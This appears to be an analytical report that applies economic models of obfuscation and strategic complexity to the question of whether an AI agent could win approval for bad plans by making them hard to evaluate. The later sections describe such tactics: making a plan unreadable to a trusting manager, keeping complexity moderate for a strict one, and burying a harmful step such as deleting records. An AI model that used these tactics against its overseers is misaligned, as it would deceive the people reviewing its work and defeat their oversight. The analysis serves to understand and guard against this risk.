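Models of pricing usually find that competition leads firms to confuse customers more. Complexity is profitable in these models because it keeps a customer away from rivals, or wins a customer who would otherwise have gone to a cheaper rival. Ellison and Wolitzky note that a monopolist would have no incentive to obfuscate in any version of their model, and conclude that obfuscation is a consequence of competition.

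More competitors can strengthen a firm's incentive to make its prices complex. Uninformed buyers spread evenly across all n firms instead of going to the cheapest, so a firm gains from complexity whenever its chance of being the cheapest is below 1/n. If two firms draw their prices independently from the same distribution, this holds for the more expensive half of possible prices. With ten firms, it holds for about 77% of them, because even a fairly low price rarely beats nine others. In Carlin's model, prices may even rise as more firms enter.

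The effect of competition on obfuscation varies across models. Ellison and Wolitzky describe a model by Ran Spiegler in which each buyer can evaluate a product on only one of its many dimensions. In that model, more firms mean more obfuscation, but average prices stay the same. In Ellison and Wolitzky's own model, going from one seller to several creates obfuscation, but once there are enough firms, adding more reduces it. Prices in their model rise with the number of firms, so buyers gain less from visiting a second seller, and firms need less obfuscation to deter them. In some models of complexity outside pricing, competition reduces complexity.

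### Memory modules and structured products

In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, Ellison and Ellison (2009) studied a market where comparing prices was unusually easy. The search engine Pricewatch listed computer parts from cheapest to most expensive, and dozens of small retailers got most of their customers from it. Ellison and Ellison collected hourly prices for four kinds of memory module over a year and matched them with sales data from a firm that ran several such shops.

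Buyers were extremely sensitive to the listed price. For the firm's lowest-quality modules, the estimated elasticity of demand was −20 or more, so a 1% price increase would cut sales by about a fifth. Retailers responded by moving the cost out of the listed price. Some listed a module for $1 and added $40 for shipping at checkout. Pricewatch then required retailers to offer ground shipping for no more than $11, and one company told customers that these orders had low priority and might take two weeks to arrive.

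Other retailers sold their cheapest modules without a warranty and charged 20% for returns, or preselected upgrades that the customer had to untick. In a few cases, Ellison and Ellison could not find the advertised price on the retailer's own site.

These tactics closely resemble the response that Ellison and Wolitzky later modelled, in which firms offset better search tools by obfuscating more. The offset was incomplete, since search remained fairly effective for at least some customers.

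Some evidence also suggests that the tactics were profitable. Given how sensitive buyers were to the price of the cheapest modules, a simple textbook rule would predict markups of 3% to 6%, but the firm's average markup across its modules was about 12%. This comparison is only suggestive, because it uses data from a single retailer and a rule designed for firms that sell only one product.

Customers' ignorance was apparently only part of the explanation. When the firm charged less for its low-quality modules, it also sold more of the better ones, because people came for the cheap module and then upgraded. Competition would normally use up the profit on upgrades, as with the ink, but an earlier model of Glenn Ellison's, from 2005, gives a reason why it might not. A lower basic price mainly attracts bargain hunters, who are the least likely to upgrade, so cutting the price is less attractive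 than it looks and firms keep some of the profit. This works even if every buyer correctly guesses every price. Ellison and Ellison found evidence for it as well as for incomplete search.

More evidence comes from retail structured products, investments whose payout a bank ties by formula to something like a stock index. In a 2017 study of the European market, Célérier and Vallée found that products with more attractive headline returns tended to be more complex and riskier for the customer, and earned larger markups, as Fehr and Wu (2025) report in *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*. This is consistent with banks using a headline figure to attract investors and putting the drawbacks in the formula. But the correlation alone can't show that complexity caused the higher markups, since a complex product may cost more to design or offer something that a simple one doesn't.

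### Markets in the laboratory

Experiments can avoid this problem by varying the complexity while keeping the product the same. Beckett (2024) did this in *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets*, a study for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a United States regulator. Two sellers offered identical objects to two buyers. Each object cost the seller 100 tokens and was worth 800 to the buyer. In some markets, sellers had to state their price as a single number. In others, they could split it into as many as 8 or 16 parts, which buyers had to add up themselves.

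Average transaction prices were more than 70% higher when the price had 16 parts than when it had one. Buyers made mistakes in about 18% of their decisions, compared with about 1% when they saw a single number. Beckett's statistical model of the data shows why sellers stopped undercutting each other. A seller who matches a rival's price of 101 tokens earns almost nothing. It is more profitable to ask 115 tokens, make the price as complex as possible, and wait for a buyer to make a mistake.

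A further experiment with 192 participants compared markets with two and four sellers:

| | Average price paid, two sellers | Average price paid, four sellers | Buyer mistakes, two sellers | Buyer mistakes, four sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single price | 206 | 126 | 6% | 15% |
| Up to 16 parts | 348 | 165 | 14% | 28% |

More competition lowered prices sharply, so extra sellers don't always make matters worse for buyers. But it also roughly doubled the rate of mistakes. Some of that increase came from having more offers to compare, since mistakes rose in single-price markets too. Competition made mistakes cheaper but didn't make buyers better at judging offers. An overseer can't count on the same protection, because having several agents doesn't limit the damage that one bad plan can do.

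The evidence is mixed for Carlin's prediction that sellers who charge more choose more complexity. *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets*, another laboratory study, found stronger support for it when simulated buyers behaved as Carlin assumes than when the buyers were human.

Fehr and Wu's experiment is the most useful for thinking about AI plans, because they varied whether complexity came with any benefit. Six sellers offered phones to ten buyers over 20 rounds. Buyers saw each phone's base price immediately. A seller could attach up to six extra features, each with its own value and price. Buyers had to click to reveal these one at a time, and they paid a small charge for every second this took. Buyers couldn't refuse individual features. In a control market, the same participants saw a single figure for each phone's net value.

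In the control market, buyers soon received 97% of the available surplus, meaning the value of the phones beyond what they cost to make. But when buyers had to inspect the features and those features were worth more than they cost, buyers started with 11% of the surplus and eventually got about two thirds. Most of the loss came from high prices, since even the best phone on offer would have given them only about 80%. They lost roughly another 12% because they often failed to find that phone.

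Sellers seem to have understood that buyers did not look at every feature. They believed that buyers looked at only about three of the features on a six-feature phone, and they tended to put the worst features last. Sales were about three times as sensitive to the base price as to feature prices. In one treatment, four features were enough to create all the available surplus, but sellers attached 4.7 on average. When Fehr and Wu doubled the cost of buyers' time in a further experiment, sellers' share of the surplus from features rose from 35% to 59%, although the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

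Fehr and Wu also ran six markets in which features cost exactly as much as they were worth, so adding them to a phone only made it more complex. Three of these markets remained complex, with around five features per phone, and sellers kept about as much of the surplus as before. In the other three, phones became simpler over time and buyers eventually received nearly all of the surplus. Buyers in these simpler markets avoided complex phones even when simpler ones had the same value and price.

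A likely reason is that buyers had learned whether extra features meant a worse deal. In the markets where features added no surplus, phones with more features were usually worse deals, and buyers noticed. Where features did add surplus, such phones were usually better deals, so buyers had little reason to avoid them. Six evenly split markets are not much evidence, and the reason the two groups diverged is hard to identify because they did not differ significantly in complexity at the start. Still, the result suggests that adding complexity is safest for the seller when some of it is useful. Similarly, a manager who has learned that good migration plans are long is less likely to object to a plan with twenty unnecessary pages.

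### One proposer and no rivals

The manager is not choosing among six sellers. One agent has submitted one plan, and the manager can accept or reject it. Most of the mechanisms above don't survive this change intact:

| Mechanism | Does it need rival sellers? | Does it need naive buyers? |
|---|---|---|
| A long visit makes the next one costlier (Ellison and Wolitzky) | Yes | No |
| A long visit suggests that others will be long (Ellison and Wolitzky) | Yes | No |
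| Complex prices leave more buyers uninformed (Carlin) | Yes | Partly, as buyers don't hold complexity against the firm responsible |
| Buyers overlook add-ons (Gabaix and Laibson) | No | Yes |
| Low basic prices attract customers who won't upgrade (Ellison) | Yes | No |

In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, the agent gains nothing by wasting the manager's time if the manager has no alternative. But the company might have a second agent's plan, or one that its own engineers drafted last year, and a manager who has just read ninety pages will be less willing to start on another ninety. The manager could also ask the same agent for a new plan, but one who has never overseen a migration might assume that any plan for it must be this long, just as the homeowner assumes that all contractors are slow. So whether the alternative also takes effort to evaluate matters more than the number of agents.

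Carlin's mechanism is harder to adapt to AI plans. An expensive firm profits from uninformed buyers because they sometimes choose it by accident over a cheaper one. A manager reviewing a single plan can't mistakenly choose it over a better one, and a manager inclined to reject plans would refuse one that was too confusing to judge.

A single proposer, on the other hand, can exploit naivety just as well as many can. Step 147 of the migration plan is like the printer's ink, because a manager who judges the plan by its summary never thinks to ask what happens to the old records. The number of rivals affects only whether anyone has a reason to point this out, and plans may differ from printers in this respect. An honest printer company gains nothing by telling buyers about the cost of the ink, since they can still take advantage of its rival's cheap printer. But a manager who learns about step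 147 has no use for the bad plan and would probably turn to the agent that exposed it.

Past approvals could show an agent which managers are naive in this way, much as customer data does for Johnen's firms.

Finally, if there are no rivals and the manager knows why an agent might write a confusing plan, none of the price mechanisms gives the agent a reason to obfuscate. But firms in the price models want a sale at the highest possible price, while the agent may want only approval. A confusing plan can win approval from a manager who leans toward accepting, even one who isn't naive. Whether the agent gains from confusion depends on how the manager interprets the complexity itself, a question addressed by models in which a single proposer chooses how complex to be.

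## When a proposer gains by making a plan harder to evaluate

Two economic models, one by Asriyan and colleagues and the other by Perez-Richet and Prady, fit the manager's situation, in which there is a single proposer with no rivals. In both, the overseer is rational and takes into account why a proposer might complicate a plan. Obfuscation can still benefit the proposer, depending mostly on whether the overseer leans toward accepting or rejecting the plan.

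### One proposer, one plan and an unreliable check

The model by Asriyan and colleagues has four steps:

1. The proposer privately chooses whether the plan is good or bad, and whether to complicate or simplify it.
2. That choice and the natural difficulty of the subject, which is random, together determine the evaluation noise χ.
3. The overseer observes χ, but not how much of it the proposer caused. The overseer then checks the plan and gets the wrong verdict with probability χ.
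4. The overseer accepts or rejects.

The overseer prefers a good plan to the outside option, and the outside option to a bad plan. The proposer gets nothing from a rejected plan, something from an accepted good plan and more from an accepted bad one. The proposer might gain more from a bad plan because it takes less work. For example, an agent can finish a migration plan sooner if it skips checking that the new copies are complete.

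Complicating the plan makes high noise more likely but doesn't determine its level. This is realistic, since an agent can't know exactly how much the manager understands about databases. It also simplifies the mathematics. Any noise level can arise whether or not the proposer complicates the plan, so the overseer can apply Bayes' rule to whatever level it observes.

### What noise does for a bad plan

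Suppose for now that good and bad plans are equally complex, so the overseer learns nothing from the complexity itself. With prior μ, the probability that the plan is good after a favourable verdict is:

(1 − χ)μ / [(1 − χ)μ + χ(1 − μ)]

After an unfavourable verdict it is:

χμ / [χμ + (1 − χ)(1 − μ)]

An accept-leaning overseer starts above the acceptance bar ω, so only an unfavourable verdict can change the decision. It does so only while the second expression is below ω. Setting the two equal and solving for χ gives the noise level at which this overseer stops listening to the check:

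cutoff = ω(1 − μ) / [(1 − ω)μ + ω(1 − μ)]

A reject-leaning overseer starts below the bar and needs a favourable verdict to accept. Setting the first expression equal to ω gives:

cutoff = (1 − ω)μ / [(1 − ω)μ + ω(1 − μ)]

If a manager stands to gain or lose a million dollars, ω = 0.5 and the cutoffs reduce to 1 − μ and μ. A manager with a prior of 0.6 and a manager with a prior of 0.4 then have the same cutoff, 0.4. When χ is below 0.4, both follow the verdict, so a good plan passes with probability 1 − χ and a bad one with probability χ. When χ is above 0.4, the manager with the 0.6 prior accepts every plan and the other rejects every plan.

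| Evaluation noise (χ) | μ = 0.6: good plan accepted | μ = 0.6: bad plan accepted | μ = 0.4: good plan accepted | μ = 0.4: bad plan accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.39 | 61% | 39% | 61% | 39% |
| 0.45 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.45 increases a bad plan's chance of being accepted from 10% to 100% if the manager leans toward accepting, but reduces it to zero if the manager leans toward rejecting.

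Obfuscation can help a proposer even when the manager is strict. In the row for 0.39, where noise is just under the cutoff, a bad plan has nearly a 40% chance of approval with either manager, about four times its chance at 0.1. A reject-leaning overseer removes the gain from extreme complexity, but the proposer can still gain from moderate complexity by leaving the plan just readable enough for a favourable verdict to count.

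This is expensive for the strict manager. Of every 100 plans, 40 are good. The manager accepts 36 good plans and 6 bad ones when the noise is 0.1, for a net gain of $30 million. When the noise is 0.39, the manager accepts about 24 good plans and 23 bad ones, and gains about $1 million. Each decision is still correct given what the manager knows, but the afternoon of reading now adds almost no value.

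Good plans are also more likely to be approved when noise is very low or very high. With an accept-leaning manager, a good plan's chance of approval falls from 90% to about 60% as noise rises, then jumps to 100%. A perfect check would always approve a good plan, but if the clearest possible version still leaves a noise of 0.1, making the plan unreadable raises its chance of approval from 90% to 100%. Asriyan and colleagues give the example of a politician with a good tax reform and enough support to pass it, who may not want to risk voters reading the proposal and misunderstanding it.

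### Who complicates at each level of trust

The proposer can only make high noise more or less likely, so the decision to complicate depends on a balance of risks. Asriyan and colleagues find the balance at a noise level χ̂, defined by:

∫ χ f(χ | simplify) dχ = ∫ χ f(χ | complicate) dχ, with both integrals running from 0 to χ̂

Here f is the probability density of the noise after each choice. Each side is the probability that the noise is below χ̂ and the verdict is wrong. An accept-leaning overseer rejects a good plan only if the noise is below the overseer's cutoff and the verdict is wrong. If the cutoff is below χ̂, complicating the plan makes rejection less likely, so even a proposer with a good plan complicates it.

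With a reject-leaning overseer, a bad plan passes only if the noise is below the cutoff and the verdict is wrong. If the cutoff is below χ̂, simplifying a bad plan makes it more likely to pass. The proposer then simplifies the plan and hopes for a wrong verdict, because the noise in a more complex plan would probably exceed the cutoff.

To put numbers on this, suppose the noise can fall anywhere from 0 to 1/2. If the proposer simplifies, the density falls in a straight line from 2.5 to 1.5 over that range, and if the proposer complicates, it rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The proposer's influence is therefore modest. The value of χ̂ is 0.375, and with ω = 0.5, the formulas of Asriyan and colleagues put the thresholds μ1 to μ4 at about 0.375, 0.44, 0.625 and 0.68:

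| Overseer's prior | Proposer with a good plan | Proposer with a bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| Up to μ1 (0.375) | Simplifies | Simplifies |
| μ1 to μ2 (0.44) | Simplifies | Sometimes complicates |
| μ2 to μ3 (0.625) | Simplifies | Complicates |
| μ3 to μ4 (0.68) | May do either | Complicates |
| Above μ4 | Complicates | Complicates |

With the original manager's prior of 0.7, which is above μ4, every proposer complicates. Proposers with bad plans gain much more from this, because complicating raises a bad plan's chance of approval from about 43% to 55%, but a good plan's only from 90.5% to 91.5%.

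When the prior is 0.3, which is below μ1, every proposer simplifies their plan. A bad plan then passes 9.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% if its proposer had made it more complex.

Between μ2 and μ3, proposers complicate only bad plans, so the overseer becomes less confident that a plan is good on seeing that it is complex. In the example, the manager with a prior of 0.6 starts with odds of 3 to 2 that the plan is good. A noise of 0.45 is one and a half times as likely to come from a bad plan as from a good one, which brings the odds down to even. The manager therefore no longer approves automatically, and a bad plan with this much noise passes 45% of the time instead of always.

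The jump to 100% therefore requires an overseer who has no reason to hold complexity against the plan. Above μ4 the overseer has no such reason, because good plans are just as complex. Complexity is then no evidence of bad quality at all, let alone proof. (It never counts in a plan's favour either, since Asriyan and colleagues show that no equilibrium has proposers complicating good plans and simplifying bad ones.)

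The prior also has to match how often the proposer chooses good plans. If the overseer trusted too much, nearly every plan would pass and the proposer would offer only bad ones, while if it trusted too little, bad plans would rarely pass and the proposer would gain more from good ones. Apart from an equilibrium in which the overseer rejects everything, the equilibrium prior is the one at which the proposer gains equally from offering either kind of plan. In the numerical example, that prior is 0.7 if the proposer values an accepted bad plan about 1.7 times as much as an accepted good one.

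### If simplifying made the check perfect

Obfuscation disappears from this model if a simplified plan lets the overseer see its quality without error. Asriyan and colleagues prove it as follows:

1. The proposer can always get a good plan accepted by simplifying it. So in equilibrium a good plan must pass for certain.
2. Suppose proposers sometimes complicated good plans. These plans would still have to pass for certain, so the overseer would have to accept them whatever the verdict.
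3. A complicated bad plan would then pass for certain too. Since bad plans pay more, the proposer would supply nothing else, and the overseer would reject everything. That contradicts step 1.
4. So good plans are always simple. A noisy plan must be bad, and the overseer rejects it. A simple bad plan fails the perfect check, so the proposer has no reason to make a bad plan in the first place.

This is close to the classic argument that honest sellers make themselves clear and everyone else is found out. That argument requires a perfect check, which rewriting ninety pages of interdependent steps is unlikely to provide. A better check still helps because it reduces what a proposer gains by being unreadable. If an accept-leaning manager would approve any unreadable plan, a proposer with a good plan can raise its chance of approval by making the plan unreadable. The increase equals the check's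 remaining noise, so it is ten percentage points at a noise of 0.1 and one point at 0.01.

In *Strategic Complexity*, a discussion of an earlier version of the paper, Malenko (2018) questions the assumption that the overseer can't see whether a proposer has chosen to make a plan complex. Voters can see how many pages a bill has, and an investor can count the contingencies in a contract. If the choice is visible, a proposer with a good plan can stand out by being transparent, because transparency hurts a proposer with a bad plan more. But if clear bad plans sometimes pass, a proposer with a bad plan would do better to be clear too, since complexity would reveal that the plan is bad and the overseer would refuse it.

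### When good and bad plans look equally complex

Copying is central to the model by Perez-Richet and Prady. The proposer already knows whether the plan is good and chooses only its complexity. Moving away from a good plan's natural level of complexity carries a penalty, and the proposer can also submit nothing. The overseer sees the exact complexity chosen and then decides how thoroughly to understand the plan. Each further step in understanding takes more effort when the plan is more complex. The overseer then gets a score, which tends to be higher for good plans, and accepts the plan if the score is above some cutoff.

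The overseer has one loss from wrongly accepting a bad plan and another from wrongly rejecting a good one. The acceptance bar is the loss from wrongly accepting divided by the sum of the two, so "accept-leaning" and "reject-leaning" mean the same as before.

Perez-Richet and Prady assume that a proposer with a bad plan can make it as complex as a proposer with a good plan would be willing to make theirs. If good plans had a recognisable level of complexity, proposers with bad plans would therefore copy it. All submitted plans end up equally complex, so the overseer learns nothing from their complexity.

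That leaves open which level they share. Many levels can be stable, including very high ones. A convention of ninety-page plans could survive if the manager took any other length as a sign of a bad plan. Perez-Richet and Prady pick the level that is best for proposers with good plans. They reason that such a proposer could move to its preferred level, and proposers with bad plans would have to follow or reveal that their plans are bad. This is plausible when proposers anticipate how a manager will interpret a change of style. It is less obviously right for an AI system whose style came from training. The usual technical criteria for discarding implausible equilibria don't settle which level would be shared.

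In this model, the overseer scrutinizes a more complex plan less because it takes more effort to understand. The plan's score is also less precise, so the overseer relies more on the prior and changes the cutoff for acceptance. An overseer who leans toward accepting now rejects only plans with a very low score, while one who leans toward rejecting accepts only those with a very high score.

With a reject-leaning overseer, added complexity hurts a good plan by making it harder to recognise and raising the score it needs. Perez-Richet and Prady prove that proposers in this case never raise complexity above its natural level. With an accept-leaning overseer, added complexity still makes a good plan harder to recognise, but it lowers the score the plan needs.

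A numerical version makes the conflict easier to see. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at d for good plans and at −d for bad ones. Better understanding means a larger d. As a measure of noise, take the share of plans that a reader would misjudge by accepting every score above zero. For an overseer with a prior of 0.6 and a bar of 0.5, the best cutoff is about −0.2/d, which gives:

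| Distance d | Evaluation noise | Good plan accepted | Bad plan accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 98% | 3% |
| 1 | 16% | 89% | 21% |
| 0.45 | 33% | 82% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 89% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 98% | 97% |

When the noise is below 33%, a little more complexity makes a good plan less likely to pass. Above 33%, more complexity makes it more likely to pass, because the overseer becomes lenient faster than good plans become hard to recognise. For bad plans, more complexity raises the chance of passing at every noise level.

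Perez-Richet and Prady turn this into a sufficient condition for complexity inflation, meaning that every proposer goes above the natural level. For bell-shaped scores, the condition is that even the best understanding the overseer could achieve leaves d below:

√( ½ ln[ μ(1 − ω) / ((1 − μ)ω) ] )

They also assume that simplifying a plan below its natural level has some downside and that proposers value approval enough to submit plans. With ω = 0.5 and a prior of 0.6, the limit is d = 0.45, so inflation is certain if the overseer misjudges a third of plans even when reading as carefully as possible. With a prior of 0.7, the corresponding share is about 26%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so inflation may also occur with better readers.

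Once this condition holds, only the effort of adding complexity restrains proposers. In an extension where adding complexity takes no effort up to some maximum, every proposer chooses the maximum. This case is worrying for AI because a language model can add forty pages to a plan with almost no effort.

More complexity always leaves the overseer worse off in this model. Other people may lose even more. Suppose the manager is keen to finish the migration, while customers care mainly about their records. Complexity then harms the customers twice, by reducing scrutiny and by making an overseer who is already too lenient for them more lenient still. (If the customers leaned further towards acceptance than the manager, extra leniency could in principle benefit them.)

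The two models seem to disagree about strict overseers. In the model by Asriyan and colleagues, a proposer with a bad plan may gain from moderate complexity, whereas Perez-Richet and Prady find that all proposers simplify. The results differ mainly because of what the overseer can see. A proposer with a bad plan must copy the simple style of good plans if the overseer can see how much complexity was chosen, but not if the proposer can blame a difficult subject. When Perez-Richet and Prady make complexity unobservable in another extension, proposers with good plans still simplify for a strict overseer, but those with bad plans may complicate. The manager sees all ninety pages but doesn't know how many the migration required, so the result for unobservable complexity is probably the relevant one.

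### Setting the cost of information in advance

The proposers discussed so far know whether their plans are good. *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025) instead studies a firm that chooses how hard its product is to learn about before anyone knows whether the product is right for the buyer, so the buyer can't infer anything from the difficulty. An AI system's writing habits are somewhat similar, because training fixes them before the system has come up with any particular plan.

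The buyer in this model is *rationally inattentive*, which means they decide what to learn, and how much, by weighing the value of the information against its cost. That cost is the reduction in the buyer's uncertainty multiplied by λ, which the firm controls. Linhares and Monte measure uncertainty by entropy, −μ ln μ − (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ). If λ is zero, the buyer learns the truth, and if λ is high enough, the buyer learns nothing and relies on the prior.

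When quality can take two values and the firm only wants a sale, there are three outcomes. If the buyer would buy on the prior alone, the firm makes learning prohibitively difficult. If the prior is below the threshold for buying and that threshold is below 1/2, the firm chooses an intermediate level of difficulty. Otherwise, it is fully transparent.

The intermediate case requires a buyer who loses fairly little from a mistake. Suppose a good product gains the buyer 2 and a bad one loses 1, so the buyer buys only if the probability that the product is good is at least 1/3. The prior is 0.25. Under transparency, the buyer buys 25% of the time. At the firm's best value of λ, about 0.76, the buyer investigates a little and ends up either 5% or 75% sure that the product is good. The buyer then buys about 28% of the time, a small gain for the firm, but the buyer's expected payoff, net of the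 information cost, falls from 0.5 to about 0.16.

A larger loss from a mistake can help this buyer. If buying a bad product lost the buyer 2 instead of 1, the bar would rise to 1/2 and the firm would choose transparency. The buyer would then never buy a bad product, and the expected payoff would return to 0.5. Linhares and Monte prove that a large enough increase in the loss from a mistake always has this effect.

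Their result implies full transparency for the strict manager with ω = 0.5 and μ = 0.4. Malenko reaches a different answer in a similar case, where an uninformed proposer chooses the noise of a check that errs equally in both directions. With these numbers, the proposer would choose a noise of 0.4, raising the acceptance rate from 40% under transparency to 48%.

The difference comes from who designs the check. In Linhares and Monte's model, the buyer decides what to investigate. If wrongly buying and wrongly refusing are equally bad, the buyer wants as much certainty before buying as before refusing. Suppose investigating becomes harder, and the buyer ends up either 20% or 80% sure that the product is good. Those beliefs must average to the buyer's initial 40%, so the buyer can be 80% sure only a third of the time, and sales fall from 40% to 33%. A manager who can direct the investigation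 is therefore better protected than one who has to rely on the impression the document gives.

Linhares and Monte also consider a buyer choosing among ten options, only one of which is good. Each option is 20% less likely to be the good one than the option before it. A firm that wants to sell the likeliest option prevents the buyer from learning more, so the buyer always picks that option. A firm that wants to sell the least likely option is fully transparent, and one that favours the third option makes learning moderately difficult. An agent that submits several alternative plans would likewise gain most from making them hard to compare if its favourite already looked best.

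### How well the assumptions fit an AI proposer

All of these results depend on an overseer who knows how unreliable the check is. Suppose the manager with a prior of 0.4 faces a noise of 0.45 but believes it is 0.1. A manager who knew the true noise would refuse every plan. This manager instead follows the verdict and accepts 45% of bad plans, believing that a plan that passes has an 86% chance of being good when the true chance is 45%. A strict prior does not protect against complexity that the overseer fails to notice. Overseers could well make such mistakes. Jin and colleagues found that most obfuscation in their disclosure game was profitable because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing complex reports.

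The same misjudgement makes a trusting manager safer. Someone with a prior of 0.6 who overestimates their own understanding would follow the verdict and refuse 55% of bad plans, whereas a manager with the same prior who judges their understanding accurately would approve them all. An agent therefore benefits from a plan that is obviously beyond a trusting manager, but with a strict manager it benefits from one that seems easy to follow and is easy to misread.

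The assumption that errors are symmetric probably makes obfuscation look less effective than it is. An agent can describe the savings clearly and bury the deletion in step 147, so the manager recognises every good plan but misses many flaws. Malenko notes that an uninformed proposer would do better with uneven noise of this kind. With ω = 0.5 and μ = 0.4, the manager accepts a favourable verdict if at least half of the plans that pass are good. Out of every 100 plans, all 40 good ones can pass, and so can 40 of the 60 bad ones. A bad plan then has a 67% chance of being accepted by a strict manager, compared with at most 40% under symmetric errors.

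In equilibrium the overseer's prior is also correct, but an overseer needs experience to form a correct prior. A manager who approves hundreds of small plans and sees how they turn out could form a nearly correct one, but a manager who approves a single migration in fifteen years can't. A track record with last year's version of the agent also may not apply to this year's. Suppose the manager's prior that a plan is good is 0.6, but only 30% of the new agent's plans are good. At a noise of 0.45, the manager approves everything and loses $40 million per 100 plans. The models exclude this case because they assume a rational overseer, who would already have lowered the prior.

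The assumption that the proposer wants acceptance fits AI agents better, because training that rewards approval creates this payoff. An agent rewarded only for outcomes, including the outcome of a correct rejection, would not have this reason to obfuscate. But Asriyan and colleagues find that even a proposer who would rather have a good plan accepted than a bad one makes its plan more complex when the overseer is trusting enough, because a rejection still earns the proposer nothing.

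Malenko's related objection is that a bank with a good product could make it transparent and charge more for it, so the model may not suit banks very well. It better suits a politician seeking votes. An AI agent is more like the politician, because it usually can't charge the manager more for a clearer plan.

Finally, the proposer in these models knows which way the overseer leans, but an AI agent may have to guess. Suppose the agent thinks the overseer is accept-leaning with probability q, and the overseer does not yet treat complexity as evidence about the plan. An unreadable plan would then be approved with probability q. A bad plan with noise just under 0.4 would pass about 40% of the time whichever way the overseer leans, so making it unreadable helps only if q is above about 0.4. A good plan with noise of 0.1 already passes 90% of the time, so making it unreadable helps only if q is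 above 0.9. If q is between those values, only proposers with bad plans would choose to make them unreadable, and an overseer who realised this would have good reason to count an unreadable plan as a bad sign.

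## Evidence on how people judge complex reports and AI output

An AI gets much less reward for writing an unreadable plan if its overseer counts unreadability as a bad sign. Whether people do this, and how often they wrongly think they have understood something, are empirical questions.

Three claims about AI systems are easily confused but need separate evidence. The first is that evaluators make more mistakes when work is complex. The second is that training can favour work that is hard to check, even if nobody intends it. The third, and most worrying, is that a model might deliberately complicate a plan to get it approved. Evidence for the first two doesn't establish the third, because a model could unknowingly produce unreadable work that misleads its evaluators.

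### Hiding a number in a sum

The clearest evidence about evaluators' mistakes comes from the game by Jin and colleagues in which a sender can report a secret number plainly or as a long sum. The 294 participants each played 30 rounds. In every round, the computer paired players at random and made one player in each pair the sender. The sender earned more if the receiver guessed a high number, while the receiver earned more for an accurate guess. The sender chose only the length of the report, and the computer filled it with numbers between −10 and 10. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess, after which both players learned the secret number.

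Senders in this game had no honest reason to make a report complex. By the classic argument about honest sellers, receivers should therefore have assumed that a complex report hid a low number, and every sender with a number above 1 should have reported it plainly.

In practice, senders used five or fewer numbers in less than half of their reports. When the secret number was 1 or 2, more than 72% of reports contained at least 15 numbers, and most contained the maximum of 20. When it was 9 or 10, more than 72% contained five or fewer. When it was in the middle of the range, about a third contained at least 15.

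Receivers' guesses were off by about 0.24 on average when the report was a single number and by about 1.28 when it had 20 numbers (about 1.0 excluding receivers who ran out of time, for whom the computer guessed at random). The errors helped senders with low secret numbers, who had something to hide. The average guess was about 1.2 too high when the secret number was 1, but only 0.4 too low when it was 10. By Jin and colleagues' measure, senders with a 2 could expect to earn 71% more than if everyone had reported plainly and receivers had known it.

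With practice, senders learned to use more complexity for low numbers, and receivers reduced their losses on complex reports from about 18% of the best available payoff to about 13%. Receivers still guessed too high at the end. In earlier experiments where senders could withhold the number, by contrast, repeated feedback taught receivers to treat silence as bad news. The manager with the migration plan gets far less feedback than these players did, and much later.

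### Why receivers guessed too high

Jin and colleagues tested whether receivers were naive, meaning that they didn't realise why senders wrote long reports. At the end, the researchers asked players what the average secret number had been behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. The players' average answer was 2.5, below the true average of 3.6, so if anything they were too suspicious. Only 12.6% answered above the true average. Yet when the same people had faced such reports during the game, their average guess was 4.2.

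The other explanation is that receivers trusted their own arithmetic too much. Jin and colleagues gave 160 of the players a test with four sums of 20 numbers each, then asked how many they had got right. About a third (33.8%) overestimated their score.

Overconfidence in their own addition can mislead even receivers who are properly suspicious of long reports. Suppose a receiver adds up the 20 numbers in a report and gets 7. Suppose also that only 5 of every 100 reports this long have a true total of 7, that the receiver adds correctly 70% of the time, and that a wrong total is equally likely to be any of the other nine possible numbers. The receiver will then get 7 from about 3.5 of the 5 reports that do total 7, but also from about 3.2 of the other 95, so an answer of 7 is right only about half the time. A receiver who is sure of the sum will guess 7 anyway, even knowing that long reports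 usually hide low numbers.

Some guessing errors would occur without either bias. If the secret number is 1, for example, every wrong guess is too high. To separate these effects, Jin and colleagues built a model of a receiver who makes arithmetic errors as often as players did on the test, and compared its guesses with the real ones for complex reports:

| | Low secret numbers | Middling secret numbers | High secret numbers |
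|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average error | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 |
| Model with neither bias | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| Model with 12.6% naive receivers | +0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| Model with overconfident receivers | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 |

The middle column is the most informative. A sensible receiver would adjust a middling total downwards, because long reports tend to hide low numbers. The receivers in the study did not make this adjustment, and only the model with overconfidence reproduces their behaviour. Adding naivety to that model hardly improved the fit.

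The case for overconfidence is good but not conclusive. Jin and colleagues didn't pay players for accurate answers about their beliefs, and the beliefs people state after a game may differ from those they used while playing. In a further test, the researchers removed the opponent and told 70 people exactly how often each answer would occur. These people's errors on the lowest numbers were about a third smaller than those in the game, but the group was too small to tell whether this was chance. The game also tested only a narrow kind of complexity, adding up numbers. People know roughly how good they are at sums, whereas someone who has never overseen a database migration may have no idea how much of the plan they are missing. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which overconfidence grew with the difficulty of the task.

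The two explanations have different consequences for an overseer. A company could correct naivety by warning the manager that agents may have reasons to write confusing plans. The players in this game already knew that senders had such reasons, but this knowledge didn't protect them. Underestimating the evaluation noise is also what leaves a strict manager exposed in the single-proposer models.

### Complex reports with good news

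Complexity was a sign of bad news in the laboratory because it had no other use, but companies can have other reasons to write complex reports. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, sorted companies' quarterly results from 1994 to 2019 into ten groups by how the share price moved around the announcement, and compared how hard the accompanying reports were to read. The reports were most complex in the groups with the best and the worst news, and simplest in between. This U-shaped pattern held for several measures of complexity, including average paragraph length and the Fog Index, a readability formula based on long sentences and long words.

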